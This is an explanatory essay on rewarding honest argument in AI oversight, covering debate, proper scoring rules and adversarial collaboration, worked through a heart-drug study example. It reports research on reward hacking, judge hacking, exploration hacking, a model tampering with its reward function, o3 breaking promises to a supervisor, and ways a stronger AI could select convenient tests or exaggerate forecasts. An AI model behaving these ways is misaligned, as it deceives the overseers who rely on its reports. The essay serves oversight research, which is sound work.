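# Incentives for honest argument when humans and AI systems disagree

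## What the oversight problem is and what a reward can be tied to

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. The problem comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or another program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works when the scores are accurate, but human judges have limited skill and time. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that when a system is more able than its judges, people may be unable to tell whether its behaviour deserves a high score. Economists and social scientists have spent decades studying the related problem of how to get honest information from people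 who know more than whoever is paying them.

Suppose a health ministry gives an AI system the records of 40,000 heart patients and asks whether a certain drug prevents second heart attacks. The system returns a study concluding that the drug cuts the risk by a fifth. A human reviewer, a competent statistician with two days for the job, doubts this claim. Doctors may have prescribed the drug mainly to patients who were healthier to begin with, in which case it would look effective even if it did nothing. The study does adjust for this, but the adjustment depends on several thousand lines of code and dozens of decisions about which patients to leave out. The reviewer cannot check all of it in two days, and the reviewer's verdict will determine the system's reward.

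The simplest arrangement lets the system defend its study while the reviewer asks questions. Researchers call this consultancy. A single AI argues for one answer, nobody opposes it, and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary use of AI also looks like this, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position. In early experiments with human consultants, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

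Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides who wins. In the drug study, a second system would look for the worst flaw and might report that the adjustment ignores smoking. The reviewer could then check that one claim without reading several thousand lines.

Comparisons between debate and consultancy depend on which answer the consultant defends. Some experiments force the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the consultant argue for its own answer, so that debate differs only by adding a critic. They also explain that a judge does more harm in training by accepting bad work, which teaches the model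 that flawed reasoning is fine, than by rejecting good work, which only withholds some reward.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a concrete way to turn a verdict into a reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model to play two roles on mathematics problems: "Alice" writes a solution and "Bob" writes a critique of it. A weaker judge model reads both and votes eight separate times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The two rewards always sum to one, so each role can gain only at the other's expense. The algorithm then updates the shared model on both roles and leaves the judge unchanged.

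### Three kinds of capability gap

Most debate research studies two equally able AIs arguing before a weaker judge. The hope is that the debaters' persuasive skills roughly cancel out, so that the judge's decision depends on the facts. The judge can be much weaker. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debating model could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles by itself, while the judge could solve only 12.5%. The gap can also develop during training. Kenton and colleagues' debater began slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 66% and soon passed it.

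Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the gap on the Elo scale that chess players use, where the chance that the weaker side wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,d/400}}$$

and $d$ is the difference in rating. A chess player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. For debate they estimated that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points in general ability, if trusted models may oversee stronger ones in a chain, and less often as the overseen system gets stronger still. The figure is so much better than one in eleven because, on the questions they used, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly became more persuasive. It also rests on the assumption that the two debaters really do oppose each other, which able systems might not.

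When a human argues against an AI, the two sides' skill at arguing no longer cancels out. Suppose the reviewer takes the objection about healthier patients to a journal editor, and the AI system answers it. The system can produce a fluent reply to every version of the objection within seconds, so the reviewer may be right and still lose if the editor decides by who argued better. The reviewer needs help from another AI, or an agreement beforehand about which evidence will decide the matter.

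A strong AI may also face a weaker AI. For example, a developer who trusts an older, smaller model but not the new one might have the old model criticise the new one's work. This could work because finding a flaw can be easier than producing a flawless study. But Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just noting it. They had only five pairings, and their critics were as strong as the systems they criticised. A weaker critic would presumably have more trouble beating the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

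### When honesty is the best strategy

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people with private information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written as background to that year's economics prize, defines its basic terms. A strategy is dominant if it is a party's best choice whatever the others do. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if each is a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. For example, driving on the right is an equilibrium in France, but it is not a dominant strategy, because the best side to drive on depends on which side other drivers use.

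Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion of incentive compatibility in 1972 and applied it to rules under which telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that in quite general settings the only rule with dominant strategies is dictatorship, where one person, chosen in advance, always gets their favourite outcome. Economists therefore turned to a weaker sense of the term, in which honest reporting need only be a best response when the others are honest too. This weaker sense suits debate better because a debater's best argument nearly always depends on what the opponent will say. Buhl and colleagues accordingly require that both debaters be honest in a debate protocol's equilibrium, and that debaters with realistic computing power can reach that equilibrium in training.

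Making honesty an equilibrium may not be enough, because there may be other equilibria. Suppose two reviewers each earn a point whenever their verdicts on a study match. Half of the studies are sound, and each reviewer, working independently, judges correctly 80% of the time. If one reviewer finds a study unsound, the probability that an honest colleague reached the same verdict is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so reporting the flaw is the best response. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which each reviewer earns an average of 0.68 points per study. But they would each earn a full point per study in another equilibrium, where both call every study sound without opening it.

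*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists this among the main reasons why schemes that pay people for matching or predicting one another are rarely used in practice. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) therefore uses more precise terms. It calls a mechanism "truthful" if honesty is an equilibrium, "focal" if the honest equilibrium also pays more than the others, and "dominantly truthful" if honesty pays best regardless of what others do.

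### Paying a person and training a model

Economists built this theory for people, who know that a payment exists and change what they do to get it. For a model in training, the reward is a number that the algorithm uses to alter the model, not something the model receives. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward internally. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a selection process in which whatever patterns inside the model lead to high-scoring behaviour gain influence, and very different motives can lead to the same behaviour. A debater that cares about the truth, one that cares about the judge's approval, and one that is playing along for the sake of some later goal would all score equally well before a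 judge who never erred.

An equilibrium therefore describes the behaviour that training favours, whatever goals the model may have, but only if training reaches that equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies, such as making a damaging counterargument, so that training never reinforces them.

Whether models come to pursue the grader's approval is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner still holds the 2022 claim that reinforcement learning will not by default produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner no longer argues that a model would learn what reward is too late for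 the idea to shape its goals, since language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

Højmark and colleagues tested something less extreme than tampering. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained copies on invented documents describing either a grader that rewards finishing the task or one that rewards honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time after training on the first kind of document and 9% of the time after training on the second. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. This is compatible with Turner's view, since doing what a grader rewards is very different from seizing control of the score. For debate, though, it is the more worrying of the two findings, because a debater that adapts this closely to its judge has a strong incentive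 to engage in judge hacking, or winning through the judge's errors instead of by being right.

### Scoring a forecast against the truth

Honesty is easiest to reward when somebody eventually learns the answer. Suppose a large randomised trial of the heart drug will have results in three years, and the reviewer wants the AI system's honest probability that the trial will confirm the effect. A reward proportional to the probability the system gave to the actual result would encourage it to exaggerate. If the system believes the chance is 70% and reports $q$, its expected reward is proportional to $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$.

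A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if the forecaster's expected score is highest when the forecast is what the forecaster really believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The best-known example is the logarithmic score, which pays $\ln q$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Here is what a forecaster who believes 70% can expect:

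| Reported probability | Score if the trial confirms the effect | Score if it does not | Average at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

The honest report does best for any belief $p$. If the forecaster reports $q$, the average score is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$. (The scores are all negative, but adding the same constant to each doesn't change which report is best.) There is no second equilibrium, because there is only one forecaster, who can't influence the outcome.

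Such rules also work as training rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. They had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). On a set of questions that require combining several documents, accuracy was 62.1%, about the same as the 63.0% with the usual reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

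The choice of scoring rule matters more here than for a pure forecaster, because the model picks the answer as well as the probability. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, a model with a 50% chance of getting a question right averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an honest attempt. It can get almost exactly 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence near zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen on practical datasets. Damani and colleagues' version avoids the problem by using the Brier score. If $p$ is the chance of being right, an honest attempt then averages $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is never negative and rises with $p$.

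### What the reward can observe

Disputes over an AI's work differ in how much anyone can find out about the truth, and this determines which mechanisms are available. Scoring rules and prediction markets suit disputes where the truth comes out later, as with the drug trial. Their drawback in training is the delay, since a training run cannot pause for three years. Kenton and colleagues remark that if the answers are already known, a developer would train on them directly, without a judge.

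Other questions have an answer that someone could establish with enough work. An independent team might rebuild the heart study from the raw records in six weeks, which a ministry can arrange occasionally but not for every study. Random audits and debate are meant for questions like these. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats debate as a shortcut for a check that would take too much work to do in full, such as splitting an argument into every possible subclaim and asking a human about each. The debaters follow only the line of subclaims they disagree about, and the human rules on the last step. For a finished research paper, the team proposes a separately trained checker that debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developer would use the paper only if it passed several such debates without failing any.

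There are also questions that no check will ever settle, such as whether it was reasonable to leave out patients over 85, or whether the study is informative enough to act on. The available mechanisms for such questions compare reports with one another. Peer prediction rewards a report according to how well it helps predict someone else's, and the Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Both have the problem of multiple equilibria.

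The boundaries between these kinds of question are not always clear. For example, a replication that sometimes gets the wrong result is more than an opinion but doesn't establish the truth with certainty. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes a way to score answers to yes-or-no questions against such noisy evidence while keeping the incentives of an ordinary scoring rule. A single study usually contains all of these kinds of question, so it helps to separate them before choosing rewards.

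### True verdicts, sincere reports and agreement

A reward can also be designed to produce either sincere reports or correct verdicts. A scoring rule gives a forecaster an incentive to report its real belief, which may be badly mistaken. Debate is meant to produce a true verdict and doesn't require sincerity, much as a court can reach the right decision even when one of the advocates privately expects to lose. The word "honest" can refer to either goal. UK AISI's team defines honesty as giving correct answers, so an AI that sincerely believed in the heart drug and was wrong would be dishonest by their definition, while an economist would call the same report truthful.

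A reward could also be tied to agreement, but two parties can agree on something false. Agreement may still help a judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two AI consultants resolve their differences step by step. With the weakest judge, the collaborative protocol did 6.3% better than debate on average, and with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between two sophisticated opponents, while a strong judge can get information from the conflict itself. The benefit to the weak judge depends on the consultants having agreed because of the evidence. If they were rewarded simply for agreeing, they would earn as much for agreeing on a wrong answer about the heart drug as on a right one.

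## Agreeing in advance on the question and the evidence that would settle it

A designer can have two parties agree on a test before either knows the result, instead of rewarding them for agreeing on an answer. In one such procedure, adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design a study together and commit in advance to what each possible result would mean. Psychologists developed it for disputes between rival research groups, which usually have similar abilities, so it needs some changes before a human can use it against a stronger AI.

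In the heart study, the reviewer and the AI system would begin by writing down their disagreement in words that both accept. "Does the drug work?" is too vague, because the system might defend any reduction in heart attacks while the reviewer means the claimed reduction of one fifth. They would then choose a neutral arbiter and design a test, such as a re-analysis that adds the smoking records missing from the original study. Before anyone runs the test, each side would predict the result and write down which results would change its position. Afterwards, they would report the outcome together, along with anything they still dispute.

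Sometimes writing down the question is enough to end a dispute. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, point out that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because the two sides use the same word for different things. *Keep your enemies close* argues that behavioural scientists can pick definitions that shield a favoured theory from rejection, and that the usual open-science rules don't stop them. Designing the study jointly makes this harder, because an opponent has to approve the definitions.

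### From goal setting to the Linda problem

In an early example from 1988, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work better towards a goal they helped to set than towards one assigned to them. Erez argued that they do, while Latham argued that it makes little difference. Both had evidence from earlier studies, according to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, the American society for workplace psychologists. They asked Edwin Locke to mediate, and the three of them designed four experiments, which traced most of the disagreement to differences in the instructions. Erez had told people their assigned goal very briefly, while Latham had also tried to persuade them to accept it.

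Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented the method as new, but four months later acknowledged in an *Erratum* that Latham, Erez and Locke had used it first. The dispute in the 2001 paper was about Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect.

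Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about why people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Kahneman's explanation was that she resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Hertwig suspected the wording. The "and" in "we invited friends and colleagues" covers everyone in either group, and some people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way. He proposed using "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" instead, and predicted that the effect would vanish. Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

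Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. In two of the three experiments they also judged unrelated categories, such as high school teachers. These were the average estimates:

| Experiment | Unrelated categories | Bank tellers | Both, worded with "and" | Both, worded with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
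| 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's position. The agreement allowed each side one more experiment. Hertwig removed the unrelated category, and the effect disappeared with his wording. Kahneman then put in five categories and asked students to rank them first, and the effect came back.

Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the mistake under some conditions. They still disagreed about why the unrelated categories mattered. Kahneman thought a description on its own prompted more careful reasoning. Hertwig noted that the five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and hardly changed the one for "and are", so an experimenter could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the categories. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction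 bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated part of the study with 1,032 participants and found the effect again for Linda.

### Why anyone keeps to the agreement

People are very good at explaining away results they had agreed to accept. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls testing his ideas about visual attention against those of his wife, Anne Treisman. He would get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, then run the experiment and obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a reason why it fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of seeing the data. It is hard to think in advance of a small change to a theory that would accommodate a contrary result, but people who have seen the result can work backwards from it. They usually do so in good faith.

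An agreement therefore can't force anyone to concede, but it can make excuses harder to defend. Under the 2001 protocol, participants record beforehand how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter keeps this record and controls the data, and may publish with one side alone if the other refuses to cooperate. A scientist can still invent a clever excuse, but readers can compare it with the earlier record. Scientists can also gain from taking part, according to slides from the American Society for Nutrition (2022), which mention the reputational benefits of a public commitment to the truth and describe such projects as long-term career investments.

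Kahneman thinks science can advance this way even if the adversaries never change their minds, because everyone else can see which theory is failing. His example is behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues change how people act, for example that thinking about old age makes them walk more slowly. Its proponents never conceded after the evidence collapsed, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on it. The same would hold in oversight, where the ministry doesn't need the AI system to concede before deciding whether to trust the heart study.

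### What happened when researchers tried it

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 of them, from 13 projects, answered questions about the experience. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent had not changed their views enough. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations, and nobody thought the work was worse than their other research. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one.

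A much larger test ended similarly. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared two leading accounts of how the brain produces conscious experience. As *Beyond Cortical Signatures* recounts, proponents of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and the consortium scanned or recorded the brains of 256 participants. The results did not fully support either theory's central prediction. The consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Lucia Melloni, one of the organisers, had said in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists* that the key was for both sides to agree beforehand that the methods were good and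 that they would be willing to change their minds, though she wondered whether people are able to do so.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the procedure on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100, a question that is far harder to test. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting events. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their change to the discussion.

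The participants spent much of this time looking for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would move their estimates as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-percentage-point gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that the groups agreed much more closely about the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The worried group's median date for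 AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

No test that produces results by 2030 can settle a disagreement like that. The heart study is a better case for adversarial collaboration because a re-analysis takes six weeks and bears directly on the claim.

### Language models as organisers and as parties

Language models can do some of the preparation for an adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Models extracted the competing claims and drafted experiments to test them. The researchers refined these into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. Participants overestimated more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in the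 participants' own community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the key hypotheses were closer.

This is a better outcome than most human collaborations have reported, but as the authors acknowledge, the study had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the models may have helped or the experiments may have produced unusually clear results. The models also had no stake in the answer, whereas the AI system in the heart study would be a party to the dispute.

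In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI consultants look for the crux of their disagreement and may change sides. On 620 difficult exam questions that exactly one of the two had answered correctly, judges were right 62.1% of the time on average after this discussion, compared with 57.0% after reading two separate arguments and 49.2% after a debate. However, the better model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so the weak judges would have done slightly better by always believing that model, had they known which it was.

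On the hardest questions, judges were right about 57% of the time when they read separate arguments from one pair of models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but only about 38% of the time when they read the models' discussion. Claude Sonnet 4 had started with the right answer 63.6% of the time and GPT-4o the rest, but in discussion they often agreed on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap. Judges offered little protection against this, as the one whose decisions the paper tallied accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases.

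These models had only each other's arguments to consider. A full adversarial collaboration would also have confronted them with the result of a test, which doesn't depend on how persuasive either model is. The experiment also assumed that the consultants were trying to find the truth, and it did not train them with a reward. An AI system that earns a reward when the ministry accepts its study has a reason to argue for a wrong answer.

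### Replacing reputation with a score

A scientist who disowns a prediction may lose the respect of colleagues. An AI system in training has no career to lose, so its incentive to stand by its predictions has to come from its reward. The natural choice of reward is a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast gets the best score on average.

Suppose an independent team will redo the heart study using the missing smoking records and better data on how ill the patients were. The two sides agree that the question is whether the estimated reduction in heart attacks will still be at least 10%. Each side gives the arbiter a sealed forecast, which the arbiter will score by the logarithmic rule. Each side also states its current probability that the drug prevents heart attacks, and what that probability would be after either result.

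| | AI system | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that the reduction stays at 10% or more | 85% | 30% |
| Score if it does | −0.16 | −1.20 |
| Score if it does not | −1.90 | −0.36 |
| Belief that the drug works, before the re-analysis | 90% | 35% |
| Belief if the reduction stays at 10% or more | 96% | 70% |
| Belief if it does not | 56% | 20% |

The beliefs in the last two rows, weighted by the forecast, must average out to the present belief above them. For the AI system, 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.56 = 0.90. So if one result would make a party more confident, the other must make it less confident. The arbiter therefore needs no medical knowledge to reject a submission in which no result would count against the study.

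These numbers also show whether the test is worth six weeks. The two sides start 55 percentage points apart and would end up 26 points apart if the effect survives, or 36 if it doesn't. That makes the test a far better crux than any the AI-risk project found. If the effect disappears, the ministry can lower the AI system's 90% to 56% itself, even if the system offers an excuse for not doing so. When the results of the large randomised trial come out in three years, the arbiter can score these beliefs as well.

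The difference between the two forecast scores has a useful meaning. If the effect disappears, the reviewer is ahead by

$$\ln 0.70 - \ln 0.15 = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.15} \approx 1.54$$

The fraction, about 4.7, measures how much better the reviewer's forecast predicted the result. A ministry that had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour the reviewer's by 4.7 to 1. If the effect survives, the ministry should favour the AI system's by 2.8 to 1. The Intrepid consortium, another group testing theories of consciousness, has planned a similar comparison. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes how the consortium registers every theory's predictions and then compares the theories using Bayesian analysis.

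Paying each side its own score minus the other's gives both a reason to accept the test. Based on their own forecasts, the AI system expects to gain 0.85 × 1.04 − 0.15 × 1.54 = 0.65 points, and the reviewer expects to gain 0.77. Both would therefore agree to go ahead, although their expectations can't both be right. Each side still does best by reporting its forecast honestly, because neither can influence the other's sealed forecast.

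A prize for the better forecast would encourage dishonest forecasts. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) criticizes these projects for rarely reaching a decisive conclusion and proposes using AI to help declare winners. Declaring a winner is harmless as long as winning isn't rewarded. Suppose the AI system thinks there is a 70% chance that the effect will hold up, and expects the reviewer to say 75%. If it honestly says 70%, it wins only if the effect disappears, which it thinks has a 30% chance. Saying 76% would raise its estimated chance of winning to 70%.

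A similar danger arises if the AI system also earns something when the ministry accepts its study. If the system believes the effect has only a 10% chance of surviving but reports 85%, its forecast score falls by 1.4 points on average. It will still exaggerate if that gets the study accepted and acceptance is worth more than 1.4 points. The ministry would have to make the forecast score count for more than acceptance, or withhold any reward for acceptance until the re-analysis is done.

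The ministry also shouldn't trust the study just because the AI system forecasts well. A more capable party will usually predict results better, including results that damage its own case. Suppose the system honestly gives the effect a 10% chance of surviving. It will probably score very well, but its forecast counts heavily against the study, so the ministry learns more from the forecast than from the score.

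### Who chooses the test

Scoring keeps a party honest about a test once it has been chosen, but it doesn't stop the stronger party from choosing a convenient one. Kahneman believes that scientists do this without noticing, by selecting experiments they intuitively expect to support their view. Scientists can only guess at the results, whereas an AI system that holds all 40,000 patient records could run dozens of re-analyses privately before proposing one. It might find that accounting for smoking makes no difference but that accounting for frailty makes the effect vanish. It would then suggest the smoking test, predict the result correctly and leave the frailty problem unexposed.

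In *Assume a can opener*, Clark, Isch and colleagues propose that rival teams each look for the conditions under which their own theory should predict better than the other. Researchers of equal ability can keep each other in check this way, but a stronger AI would be much better than a human at finding such conditions. Subtracting the opponent's score from each side's own makes this imbalance worse, because the AI gains most from questions on which the reviewer is badly mistaken, whether or not those questions matter to the ministry.

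When everyone has to approve the test, even equals tend to settle on minor questions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from the Intrepid project, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises on peripheral matters. Some theories then make their predictions with little confidence. The arbiter can check for this problem using the beliefs stated in the table. If neither result would change anyone's belief about the drug by more than a point or two, the arbiter can send the parties back to find a better test.

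A stronger safeguard is to let the weaker party write the list. The reviewer might propose five re-analyses, including ones for smoking, frailty and the excluded patients. The AI system may object that one of them is invalid, and the arbiter rules on the objection. The system then seals a forecast for each remaining test, and the arbiter picks one at random to run. Since any test could be picked, the system has reason to be honest about all of them. If all five remain, the arbiter should also multiply the score by five, because otherwise the average penalty for a false forecast would be only a fifth as large.

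The draw must not depend on the forecasts. If the reviewer picked the test on which the AI system was least confident, the system would have a reason to exaggerate its confidence in the test it was most likely to fail. The quality of the list also depends on which problems the reviewer suspects. Another AI could suggest tests, provided it gains nothing if the study is accepted.

Someone other than the AI system should run the re-analysis, even though the system would be quickest. In *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team*, researchers randomly assigned 288 people to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science results. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worse than teams that used it as an assistant, and the assisted teams did no better than teams without it. Current models are more capable, and some could probably run the code better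 than most human teams, but a model checking its own study would still have a conflict of interest.

Human collaborations have tried several of these safeguards. In 2001, Mellers and her co-authors gave the arbiter control of the data and allowed each side an extra experiment. Kahneman describes neutral laboratories collecting the data for the consciousness projects, which some theorists found disconcerting. One arbiter in Isch and colleagues' survey kept herself blind to the experimental conditions until she had finished the analysis. Nobody seems to have tried drawing tests at random from a weaker party's list, or training an AI system on its registered forecasts in a dispute with a human.

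Time and money will limit how often anyone can do this. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* notes that each large collaboration on consciousness takes years and a lot of money, in a field with more than two dozen theories. Re-analysing existing records is much cheaper than scanning brains, but still too slow to do for every study.

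## Rewarding two opposed debaters

Training an AI system requires far more verdicts than anyone could obtain if each one took a six-week re-analysis of a study. Debate replaces the re-analysis with an argument that a judge can follow in minutes, but the designer needs a reward that makes arguing for the truth each debater's best strategy.

### The win-or-lose rule

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the simplest rule in *AI safety via debate*. Each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge awards the win to whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

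One example in "AI Safety via Debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge may have forgotten about passports and may never have heard of the expedited service, but each debater has a reason to mention what the other left out.

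The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer about the heart drug has to support it with further claims that fit the patient records, while the opponent only has to find one that doesn't. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If it holds, they hope both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. Both may give the same answer, since the rules don't force either debater to defend a false one.

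"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, could see only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and revealed three pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, partly because the judge now had to choose between two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, where the liar named no digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest debater still won 74.4% of the time. An important restriction in both versions was that neither debater could lie about a pixel.

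In a zero-sum game, each debater gains by exposing the other's lies. Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to score it, so the two could collude on consistent lies.

However, a reward that counts only wins and losses can encourage a losing debater to gamble. Suppose a critic of the heart study has a fair objection that would leave the judge 45% confident in the critic's side. The critic also has a misleading objection, which has a 30% chance of leaving the judge 60% confident and otherwise leaves the judge 10% confident. If the judge awards the win to the likelier side, the critic never wins with the fair objection but wins 30% of the time with the misleading one. If the reward is the judge's confidence itself, the critic gets 0.45 for the fair objection and an average of 0.25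 for the misleading one. Bowman (2023) describes a similar graded reward in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. When the judge is 75% confident in an answer, its defender gets a small positive reward and the opponent gets a small negative one.

### When arguing for the truth pays

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the debaters are equally skilled. If they disagree, the judge picks the true side with probability $q$. If they give the same answer, a coin toss decides who wins. A debater can then expect these rewards:

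| | Opponent argues for the truth | Opponent argues for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the truth | 1/2 | $q$ |
| Argue for the false answer | $1-q$ | 1/2 |

Against an honest opponent, honesty has a higher expected reward than lying if $1/2 > 1-q$, and against a lying opponent, if $q > 1/2$. These conditions are equivalent, so honesty is a dominant strategy if the judge does better than chance, and lying is dominant if the judge does worse.

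The judge therefore doesn't need to be very good, but a better judge gives a stronger incentive. Arguing for the truth gains a debater $q - 1/2$, which is 0.40 with a judge who is right 90% of the time and only 0.05 with one who is right 55% of the time. Noise in training could easily hide the smaller gain.

The condition also has to hold for each kind of question a debater can recognise. Suppose the judge picks the true side 85% of the time on nine out of ten questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the false answer matches something the judge already believes. The judge is right about 80% of the time overall, but a debater that can recognise those remaining questions earns more by lying on them. Irving and colleagues worry about this tendency to favour answers that fit existing beliefs, which psychologists call belief bias.

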